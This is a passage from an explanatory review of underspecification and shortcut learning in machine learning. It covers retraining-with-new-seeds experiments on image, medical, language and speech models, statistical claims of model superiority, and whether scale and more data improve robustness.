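Marty and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits whose colour also partly predicted the label. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they relied on shape. In another version, each picture had a small watermark that identified its source. Networks with a moderate amount of data used the shape, but those with much more learned the watermarks. Relying on watermarks improved predictions for those sources but would fail for any other. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched rules had a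 correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate feature, whereas the real networks switched gradually and mixed features.

### When retrained models agree

Getting the same kind of solution from every seed does not show that the data determined it. A developer who retrained one of Shah's networks with a new seed would get another digit reader, and might wrongly conclude that the data had ruled out other solutions. Similarly, adding a small penalty on large weights to the two-weight example makes every run end near (0.5, 0.5), with half its weight still on the misleading input.

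Different behaviour from equally accurate retrained models proves underspecification, but a lack of variation does not rule it out. A few dozen runs may all come from the same crowded part of F*. The seed is also only one of the choices that the developer made without any thought for robustness. If a different activation function or learning rate would give an equally accurate model that behaves differently, the developer's requirements have left that behaviour open, however closely the seeds agree. (Someone who insists that every setting except the seed is fixed could call the pipeline well specified, but its models would be just as fragile.)

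To find this kind of fragility, the developer has to suspect a shortcut and then vary it instead of the seed, as Shah and colleagues did when they scrambled the digits.

### Ink marks on skin

Retrained models also agree under a structural conflict, because every model with the best score has to use the fragile feature. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a skin-lesion classifier that Winkler and colleagues studied in 2019. It relied strongly on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so the ink could carry information about the diagnosis that was nowhere else in the picture. In a clinic, however, the classifier is supposed to help the doctor judge the lesion before anyone has drawn ink around it.

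Suppose the best model that uses only the skin has an error rate of 10%, and the best model that also uses the ink has one of 6%. If the developer treats differences of up to half a percentage point as ties, F* contains only models with error rates up to 6.5%, which excludes every model that uses only the skin. Changing the seed or the rule for choosing among the most accurate models will not produce a sound model, because all of the most accurate models use the ink. The developer has to change the task, for example by photographing lesions before anyone marks them, or by cropping the ink out of the training and test pictures. The error rate will then rise to 10%, but this is the error rate the model can achieve in a clinic.

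If a model could also have reached a 6% error rate using the skin alone, the problem would be underspecified. Models that rely on the skin and models that rely on the ink would both belong to F*, and a stress test on unmarked lesions could identify one that relies on the skin without lowering the held-out score. This is why D'Amour and colleagues say that building the right inductive bias into a pipeline need not reduce its accuracy on the training distribution.

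We can't be sure which description fits the real classifier without knowing how much information the ink added to what the skin showed. Retraining without the suspect feature gives some indication. If the held-out score stays as high, a sound solution was available. If it falls, either there is a conflict or training failed to find the better rule. Shah's noise-free numerical dataset contains no conflict by this check, because networks reached 100% without the simple input. The digit-and-vehicle pictures may contain a mild conflict, since GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% on the vehicles.

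### Traces of the camera

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines shortcuts that people can hardly see, unlike surgical ink, which they could notice and remove. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in a picture's pixels that depend on the lens setting, the camera model, the amount of JPEG compression and so on. These traces are related to what the picture shows. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a network can use the trace as a clue to the subject.

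Stojnić and colleagues first compared networks trained on two versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The link between compression settings and categories was slightly stronger in the larger version (0.067 against 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1). For all four architectures they compared, networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, which suggests a shared tendency more than chance differences between individual runs. But the two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that the stronger link caused the greater sensitivity.

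Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which the researchers recompressed the smaller ImageNet using 22 JPEG settings, with one setting assigned to each category. As they increased the share of pictures that followed this rule, the network became more sensitive to compression. Its accuracy rose on test pictures that followed the same rule, but its accuracy on the original test pictures fell once the link between category and compression was strong. A developer who tested only on held-out pictures from the altered collection would have seen the model improve while it was getting worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs.

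At that strength the experiment creates a structural conflict, because the compression setting gives the network extra information about the label. Natural links are much weaker, and for them the evidence points towards underspecification. Stojnić and colleagues took several widely used networks and added a layer trained to suppress compression traces. The layer also made the networks less sensitive to other traces, such as the camera model, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same or improved slightly. If accuracy had depended on the traces, it should have dropped.

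They also trained a network on pictures with random colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion, which weaken the traces. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Some of that gain may be unrelated to cameras, since these changes also make colour and fine texture less reliable clues.

Sensitivity to the traces is useful for some tasks. Networks trained with a strong link between compression and category were better at telling computer-generated images from real photographs, which depends on faint patterns in the pixels. A developer might therefore want to keep this sensitivity in a detector of fake images, although it should be removed from an object recogniser.

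## Retraining experiments that expose hidden differences

A developer can test whether a pipeline is underspecified by running it several times, changing only something that should not matter, and comparing the resulting models. D'Amour and colleagues did this in 2020 with pipelines for photographs, medical images, hospital records and text. Their networks were standard or close to the best at the time but have since been replaced, so the results describe the pipelines of 2020, though researchers still use the method.

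### How the protocol works

The developer first chooses an arbitrary detail of training, usually the random seed, and trains many models that differ only in that detail. She then checks that their held-out scores are nearly equal. A model with a clearly lower score does not belong to F*, and it may later fail a stress test simply because it is a worse model.

The researcher then gives every model the same stress test. If performance drops by about the same amount in all of them, the pipeline has a consistent weakness, perhaps because of a structural conflict or a strong inductive bias. If it drops much more in some models than in others, the pipeline is underspecified.

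Chance alone produces some spread in stress-test scores, so D'Amour and colleagues examined that spread in several ways. They compared its size with the spread of the held-out scores, or with the gaps between different types of model. They checked whether a model's rank on the held-out test predicted its rank on the stress test. If it did, the models were not really tied and the tolerance ε was too large. They also looked for evidence that the models differed systematically, since a model can do well on a particular set of examples by luck.

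Their stress tests were stratified, shifted or contrastive. A stratified test divides the ordinary test set by some attribute A and computes a separate score for each group {(x, y) : A = a}. For the cow finder, A might be the breed of cow. A shifted test uses examples from a distribution P′ that differs from P in a chosen way. The developer can create one by applying the same change, such as a blur, to every picture or by collecting new pictures on beaches.

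A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched versions of one input. For example, a developer could paste the same cow onto grass and then onto sand, and check whether the model's answer stays the same. Only the background differs, so if the answer changes, the background is responsible. An average score on beach pictures cannot isolate the cause.

### Fifty image networks

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and repeated only the final stage of its training 30 times. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial damage to the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average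 accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the most severe damage setting.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
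| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the spread in their accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 models typically differ by about 11 percentage points on pixelated pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict accuracy on damaged ones, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two included zero for every type of damage. Even averaging the predictions of all 50 networks did not beat the best single network on pixelated pictures.

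Differences among classifiers that get only 20% of their pictures right have little direct importance, because nobody would deploy such models. BiT is a better example because it still recognised about half of the damaged pictures. The spread in accuracy among its retrained versions was also about 20 times as large on pictures with changed contrast as on ordinary pictures.

The results on ObjectNet are less dramatic. The spread was about twice that on ordinary ImageNet for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT. The team compared it with the spread that would appear if errors fell at random among the models. Chance was a poor explanation on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT) but a plausible one on ordinary ImageNet (p = 0.203 and 0.474). The models therefore differed slightly in how well they handled the new photographs.

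D'Amour and colleagues also found that pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on an average of 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures but only 16.0% of ImageNet pictures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree. On both datasets, the disagreement rate was about two-thirds of the error rate.

The drop in accuracy that all the models share is much larger than the differences between them. ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% on ImageNet and 25.9% on ObjectNet, a drop of 50 percentage points, and choosing the best of the 50 seeds would probably have recovered less than one point. Retraining with new seeds measures only what varies between runs, so it does not capture most of this drop.

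### Artificial damage and natural changes

A sceptic could conclude from the table that the seed matters when software has badly corrupted the images but hardly matters when the data change naturally. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) tests this objection better, because its much larger experiment separates real differences between models from chance.

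Suppose a test has 10,000 pictures. Every run gets 9,000 of them right, and has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 1,000. All the models are then equally good, with an expected accuracy of 95%, but their scores still vary with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.25) / 10,000 = 0.16 percentage points.

More generally, let p_i be the share of runs that get picture i wrong. If the errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of the error rate on n pictures is

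(1/n²) [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_n(1 − p_n)].

Jordan subtracts this amount from the variance of the actual scores. Apart from a tiny correction, the remainder estimates how much the models would differ on an unlimited supply of pictures from the same source.

Jordan trained one network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. The estimated standard deviation due to real differences between runs was only 0.033 points. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test pictures scored just 0.02 points above average on the other half.

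Jordan then trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, 1,000 times on ImageNet. After the correction for luck, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.071 on a newer set of photographs intended to match the original. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same categories, it was 0.257 points, over seven times the figure for the ordinary test. Two other shifted collections also showed clear excess variation. The reason shifts increase this variation is unknown.

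So the effect extends beyond artificial damage, although the objection is correct that it is small for these networks. On the sketches, a group of 50 runs would on average contain one pair more than a point apart. Choosing among these runs would help a developer far less than using a training method that produces networks good at recognising sketches.

As with the genetic risk scores, the low correlations in the 2020 image experiments mainly confirm that the models score about the same on the held-out test. Evidence that they behave differently elsewhere has to come from the spread in their stress-test scores.

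Results for image classifiers may not hold for other tasks. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty and also found more variation between seeds under larger shifts. Natural shifts can also have a large effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the error rates of speech recognisers differed by at most 0.04 points on familiar recordings but by up to 8.57 points on another collection. How much the seed matters therefore depends on the task and the shift, and a developer has to measure it with a test that resembles the intended use.

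### Cameras, skin types and blood tests

The medical experiments of D'Amour and colleagues are closer to such a use. One of their models detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team trained ten versions that differed only in their starting weights for the final stage of training. Because clinics use different cameras, the team tested these versions on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

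The team measured each model's AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between the ten models on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, and AUC varies more on smaller test sets regardless of the camera. After allowing for this, the team still found more variation on the new camera (p = 0.007).

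Two of the ten models also had clearly different calibration on the new type of camera, although their calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar types. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 30% of the eyes assigned a 30% risk are diseased. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk could therefore refer different numbers of people depending on which model it uses.

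Newer work has found similar effects. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tested medical models that process both images and text, and found that the effect of the seed on calibration depended strongly on the underlying network. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined software that finds defects in microscope slides. Two training runs that differed only in the seed had false-positive rates of 4.15% and 2.82% on clean slides. The seed affected how readily the software reported a defect more than it affected overall quality.

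The evidence from skin images is much weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions, then measured accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very pale) to VI (very dark). Accuracy varied more between the models for some skin types than overall. To check whether small group sizes explained this, they shuffled the skin-type labels at random and measured the spread in groups of the same size.

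Most of the variation was compatible with sampling noise. The p-values were 0.29 for type II, 0.54 for type III and 0.42 for type V. Type IV, with 798 images, was the possible exception at p = 0.03. But with four such comparisons, the chance of at least one p-value that low by luck alone is roughly 11%. The results, which the team called exploratory, justify a larger test but do not establish that the seed affects fairness between skin types.

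The team's most detailed medical case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function common among hospital patients. Every six hours, the model uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of such an injury in the next 48 hours. Its data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients are tested in a routine morning panel, but those who need closer attention may have extra tests at other hours. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it are therefore clues to how worried the staff were. A model that uses these clues may do well in the hospitals where it was trained but badly in one with a different routine.

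D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent network, an architecture that processes a record step by step. They then altered the test records. In one version, they moved each patient's record to a different time of day. In another, they also removed blood tests that were not part of a basic panel. The creatinine values stayed the same, so a model that relied on them alone would have given the same prediction.

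The models did worse on the altered records, and their scores moved further apart. The team scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it picked out the rare patients who went on to have an injury. On the original records, the best and worst of the 15 models were about 1.2 points apart at any given time of day. The gap grew to between 1.4 and 1.6 points after the team changed the time, and to between 1.6 and 2.0 after it also removed blood tests.

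Most of that gap came from differences between the three types of network. In the early-morning results, for example, the five LSTM models were 0.21 points apart on the original records and 0.53 points apart after both changes. For another type, the gap between seeds shrank slightly, from 0.57 to 0.45. Any important effect of the seed is barely visible in the average scores.

Individual predictions show the differences between models more clearly. The team compared two LSTM models that differed only in the random seed, counting how often altering the records changed a warning of kidney injury into an all-clear. When the team moved early-morning records to the night and removed tests, one model dropped 1,700 warnings and the other 1,663. Only 646 of the dropped warnings were common to both models, so despite their similar totals, the models would have missed mostly different patients. Dropped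 warnings were rare, occurring for well under 1% of the early-morning creatinine measurements, and the altered records were artificial.

The team also trained a model without the time of day as an input. Its held-out score was 36.8, slightly above the other models' 34.6 to 36.6, so there was no structural conflict between scoring well and leaving out that input. However, the team could still predict the time of day with 85% accuracy from the new model's internal calculations, because other entries in the record reveal it.

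### A hundred language models

BERT was a widely used language model in 2020. Its developers first trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of text (pretraining) and then adapted it to a particular task with labelled examples (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version five times with different seeds. For each task, they fine-tuned each of the five pretrained models 20 times, producing 100 models.

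In one task, the model rated how similar two sentences were in meaning. The correlation of its ratings with human ones was between 0.87 and 0.90 for all 100 models. The team then used a contrastive test to see whether the models associated jobs with one sex. For the job of doctor, they calculated

sim(woman, doctor) − sim(man, doctor),

where sim is the model's similarity rating for two sentences that differ only in which person is walking. A model with no such association would give a value near zero. They repeated this for many jobs and compared the results with the percentage of women in each job according to US labour statistics.

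The correlation with the job statistics ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy varied only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between quite different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. Accuracy had little relation to the strength of the association (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), which suggests that a model did not need the stereotype to do the task well.

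Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar associations regardless of their fine-tuning seed, especially on the pronoun task. A company that downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it may therefore inherit a tendency that came from the random seed someone else used in pretraining. The five pretrained models also differed when the team tested them directly on StereoSet, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped completions of a sentence. Their combined scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public ranking, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

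Word2vec is an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers. All 20 word2vec models, retrained with different seeds, showed strong associations with gender. Associations with race varied much more, and their statistical significance often depended on the seed. The training text seems to have determined the gender associations but only partly determined the racial ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training examples, pairs in which one sentence follows from the other tend to share many words, so counting shared words is a useful shortcut. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The HANS stress test consists of pairs on which such shortcuts don't help. Other tests add spelling errors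 or irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true".

All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main held-out test, but their scores varied much more on most of the stress tests. Earlier research had shown that the fine-tuning seed could cause such differences, and this experiment showed that the pretraining seed could too. Held-out accuracy barely predicted accuracy on HANS (a rank correlation of 0.07) and was a somewhat better predictor of accuracy on text with spelling errors (0.40). Accuracy on one stress test was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another, unless the two tested similar skills. A developer who selects the model with the best HANS score therefore learns little about how it handles misspelled text.

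These experiments used the large version of BERT, which was unusually unstable, so another model might well have shown a smaller spread in stress-test scores. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task and estimated how much the runs really differed on ordinary test data. The standard deviation was 2.08 points for the large version and 0.21 for the smaller one. However, the 100 models in the 2020 experiment scored within a point of one another on the held-out inference test, so failed training runs cannot explain their different stress-test scores.

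### Claims that one medical model beats another

Variation between seeds also makes it harder to tell whether a new method is better than an old one. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical-imaging conference. Over 80% of the papers highlighted the top-scoring method, but only 13% of those on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour) used a statistical test to support the claim.

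The typical gain over the runner-up was one percentage point, and the typical test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. Christodoulou and colleagues used these figures to estimate the probability that the supposed winner was no better than the runner-up. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers.

Their estimate covered only the luck of which images were in the test set. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the luck of the seed. For segmentation, the probability of a false claim is approximately the area under a bell curve to the left of −g/SE, where g is the gap between the two scores and

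SE² = 2s²(1 − r)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here n is the number of test images, s is the standard deviation of the scores from image to image, and r measures the extent to which the two methods succeed and fail on the same images. The new terms, δ_A and δ_B, are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. The team used s = 0.197 and r = 0.67, and set each δ to 0.01 (one percentage point), a middle value from earlier retraining studies.

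With these values and a one-point gap, the probability of a false claim on 62 test images is 31% without the seed terms and 34% with them. With ten times as many images, the figures are about 6% and 26%. Even with unlimited test images, the probability with the seed terms stays at 24%, because more images do not reduce the variation between seeds. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a gap generally has to exceed three points before a reader can be confident in it.

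That conclusion depends heavily on δ, and one percentage point may be too high. The retraining studies behind that value had between 16 and 188 test cases. Jordan shows that when a well-behaved two-class model is retrained, its scores have a variance of about R/(2n) even if all the resulting models are equally good, where R is the error rate and n is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10% and 100 test cases, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. The formula applies only roughly here because it is for accuracy and the retraining studies used other measures. Still, much of the variation they attributed to the seed could be due to which test images were used, and the calculation already includes that variation in the term with n.

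Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their values come from small datasets and expect less variation on larger ones. *Nanopath* (2026), which describes models that analyse microscope images of tissue, reports much less variation. Its developers trained two versions with three seeds each, and the standard deviations of the final score were about 0.23 and 0.04 points.

The calculation also uses "underspecification" more loosely than the 2020 experiments did, to cover variation in the ordinary test score, on which the 2020 models were nearly tied. Sanchez and colleagues suspect the differences are larger within groups of patients, such as those from one hospital or of one sex, but did not measure this.

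Researchers can retrain their own models instead of guessing δ. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* suggests, as a rule of thumb, not reporting differences smaller than about twice the standard deviation between seeds. Similarly, *Nanopath* counts a change as a reliable improvement only if it raises the score by at least 0.4 points.

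## Whether larger models and more data remove the problem

The 2020 retraining experiments used networks that are small by today's standards. Developers have since trained much larger models on far more data, and they have some reason to hope that this makes models robust as well as accurate. A model that has seen cows in every kind of place gains less from using grass to recognize them. There is also good evidence that when held-out accuracy rises, accuracy on unfamiliar data usually rises too.

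### A line through a thousand models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested them both on held-out pictures and on pictures from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often fell close to a straight line, provided that they rescaled both axes:

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + offset.

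Here acc_P is the held-out accuracy, acc_Q is the accuracy on the new pictures, and Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. The rescaling stretches the ends of the accuracy range, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes larger than a rise from 58% to 59%. For example, with a slope of 0.7 and an offset of zero, a model with 90% held-out accuracy would get 81.5% on the new pictures, and one with 99% would get 94.8%.

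Miller and colleagues took 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a newer set of images built to match it. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.997), and for 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are decades older than deep learning, lay on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's settings, length of training or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it.

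If every model in F* lay exactly on such a line, equal held-out accuracy would guarantee equal average accuracy in use, and the developer could pick the model with the best held-out score. Miller and colleagues conjectured that this is true to within one percentage point for several shifts.

They also worked out a simplified case that produces the line. Two classes of input cluster around the points μ and −μ, with noise of standard deviation s in every direction. In the new data, μ is a times as long, the noise is g times as large, and the centres have moved a distance b in some direction v. For a linear classifier whose weight vector u has length 1,

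Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (a/g) Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (b/gs)(u·v).

Only the last term can separate two models with the same held-out accuracy. If v is a random direction in d dimensions, u·v is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 with 10,000 inputs, so all the models lie close to one line. If somebody chooses v to hurt a particular model, u·v can be as low as −1. D'Amour and colleagues' theorem about random-feature models relies on such a choice, so the two results are compatible.

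### Equally accurate models off the line

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. In one task, models looked for breast cancer in small patches of tissue slides and were tested on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs left a great deal of variation, so the seed was not the only cause. Even adding ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures weakened the pattern, giving an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the pictures themselves.

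Higher accuracy on held-out data can also go with lower accuracy on data from other distributions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce this negative relation. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), where ID and OOD mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution, reports it outside artificial examples.

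Even if a line fits the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data almost perfectly, models with the same held-out accuracy can still differ on the new data. Suppose a collection ranges from very poor models to excellent ones, and their accuracy on the new data has a standard deviation of 20 points. Ignoring the rescaling, an R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, which is a standard deviation of √0.01 × 20 = 2 points. The best and worst of 50 models with the same held-out score would then typically differ by about 9 points. That gap matters to a developer choosing between her last few candidates, because the trend mostly describes how they differ from models she would never have considered.

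A model can also have higher average accuracy than another but do worse on one group, which the average does not show. Suppose the new test contains 900 cows in unfamiliar fields and 100 on beaches. One model finds 95% of the cows in fields and 40% of those on beaches, for a total of 895. Another finds 90% and 70%, for a total of 880. The first model misses twice as many of the cows on beaches as the second.

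Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted tests for groups like this and found some on which the usual trend fails. They report that such a group sometimes makes up more than half of the test. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, their chest X-ray results showed that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high. A search for exceptions will always turn up a few by chance, so it matters that the examples in each group had something recognisable in common.

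The choice of test can also produce the trend. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen et al. argue that many popular tests lack the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful. In the two-weight example, a researcher whose new data still had x₁ = x₂ would wrongly conclude that held-out accuracy was a reliable guide to accuracy under shift.

Developers often have no labels for the new data, so some forecast a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with other models. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that these forecasts are systematically too high when the training data contain a misleading correlation. This is expected because two models that recognize cows by the grass around them will agree about a cow on a beach and both be wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared many forecasting methods, likewise found that the methods failed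 on datasets whose groups had strong misleading correlations.

### What size and data did for 194 models

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen said that researchers in his field tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest check of that assumption. It compared 194 public models that match images with text. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion weights and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

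Besides accuracy on ImageNet, the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, on two tests, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, the model has to tell whether a person's hair is blonde, and the misleading clue is the person's sex. In UrbanCars, it has to tell whether a car is a city type or a country type. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so the model has to ignore two misleading clues. The table gives rank correlations across all the models, and then the results of 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size.

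| | ImageNet, overall | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better | 25 | 10 | 12 |

Larger models were nearly always better on ImageNet, but they were not reliably better on the worst groups. The results from Sarridis and colleagues don't establish their stronger conclusion that size lowers worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The individual changes ranged from −48 to +35 points, with a standard deviation of about 24. The standard error of the average would therefore be nearly 5 points even if the 26 comparisons were independent, which they aren't, because the same models appear in several of them.

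The near-zero correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars also depends somewhat on how the classes are described to the models. It rose to 0.19 when the researchers used 80 different phrasings. The correlation with the amount of data was still much higher, at 0.49.

In the UrbanCars pictures, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the type of car, but 0.16 when both were misleading. The correlations between the amount of training data and accuracy were 0.53 and 0.54 in the same two cases. Larger models may therefore be getting better at using context, which helps only when the context is right, whereas more training data went with higher accuracy in both cases. This does not contradict the argument of Marty and colleagues that more data from one distribution will not stop models from relying on a perfect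 shortcut, because web collections generally become more varied as they grow.

Curation, the selection of better examples from a raw collection, helped less consistently than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. They credit it with a gain of 25 points because models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. But the two groups of models also differed in design. When filtered and unfiltered sets of about a billion examples were drawn from the same raw pool, models trained on either set averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered set averaged 81.1%, and those trained on the unfiltered set averaged 52.7%. So curation can help a lot, but its effect depends on how the examples are chosen and which shortcut matters.

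The clearest result is that two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. The two came from different pipelines, so the gap is not evidence about the random seed, but it matters to anyone who downloads a model because of its ImageNet score. All the models tested were smaller than many now in use, and nobody had adapted them to either task.

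### Six runs of one speech model

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the 2026 study of speech recognisers, changed only the seed between runs. The researchers adapted Granite-Speech-2B, which joins an audio encoder to a language model with 2 billion weights. They left both parts unchanged and trained the connection between them and a small set of added weights on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. All six runs began from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and which units dropout randomly switched off during training.

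The study measured word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred spoken. The six runs had a spread of 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks and 8.57 on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from other sources. The run that did best on the audiobooks, which a developer would usually choose to release, did worst on Common Voice. With six practically tied runs, this would happen by chance one time in six. The held-out score was no help in choosing between the runs, but this result doesn't show that a better score was harmful.

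The difficulty of the recordings explains part of the increase. As a share of the average error rate, the standard deviation between runs was 1.1% on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-weight model, four times as large. Three runs spanned 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The larger model may have narrowed the spread, but some of the narrowing comes from having fewer runs. Three draws from a bell curve span on average about two-thirds as much as six, so the figure comparable to the earlier six runs is closer to 4 points. Three runs are too few to show that size made the system steadier, but the problem was still present in the larger model.

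The study's main purpose was to measure gaps between groups of speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate, which varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. A researcher with only one run would have reported a margin of uncertainty 1.76 points wide, because the usual calculation accounts only for the choice of test recordings.

To judge the size of the seed's effect, the researchers compared it with that of a deliberate design choice. They varied how strongly the system compressed the audio, from 168 units per ten seconds of speech down to 63, and examined 30 measures of inequality between groups defined by characteristics such as ethnicity, sex, age and accent. After training on 460 hours, changing the seed produced more variation than changing the compression on 23 of the 30 measures. After training on 960 hours, including 500 hours of more varied recordings, it did so on only 6.

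More data alone does not seem to explain that fall. When the researchers increased the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours, the variation between seeds rose by a factor of 1.37. Going through the 460 hours three times also increased it. They also changed the variety of the recordings while keeping their number the same, and the results pointed towards variety but were not statistically significant. The count of 6 out of 30 compares the two effects, so it could also have fallen partly because compression came to matter more.

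The study turns the variation between seeds into a rule for comparing two systems that researchers have each trained once. If retraining gives scores with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs of the same system has a standard deviation of √2 σ. About 95% of such differences are smaller than

1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ.

The study's main measure was the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Its σ was 0.108 at 460 hours, so two systems' scores have to differ by more than 0.30 before the difference is good evidence that one is better. If both systems had an overall error rate of 10%, their gaps between groups would have to differ by more than 3 percentage points.

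The multiplier comes from ordinary statistics, but σ has to be estimated from the pipeline in question. The researchers caution that their values, from six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They studied one family of models, in English only, with much less data than a company would use. Every run also started from the same weights, so training from scratch might produce more variation.

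### Seeds in large language models

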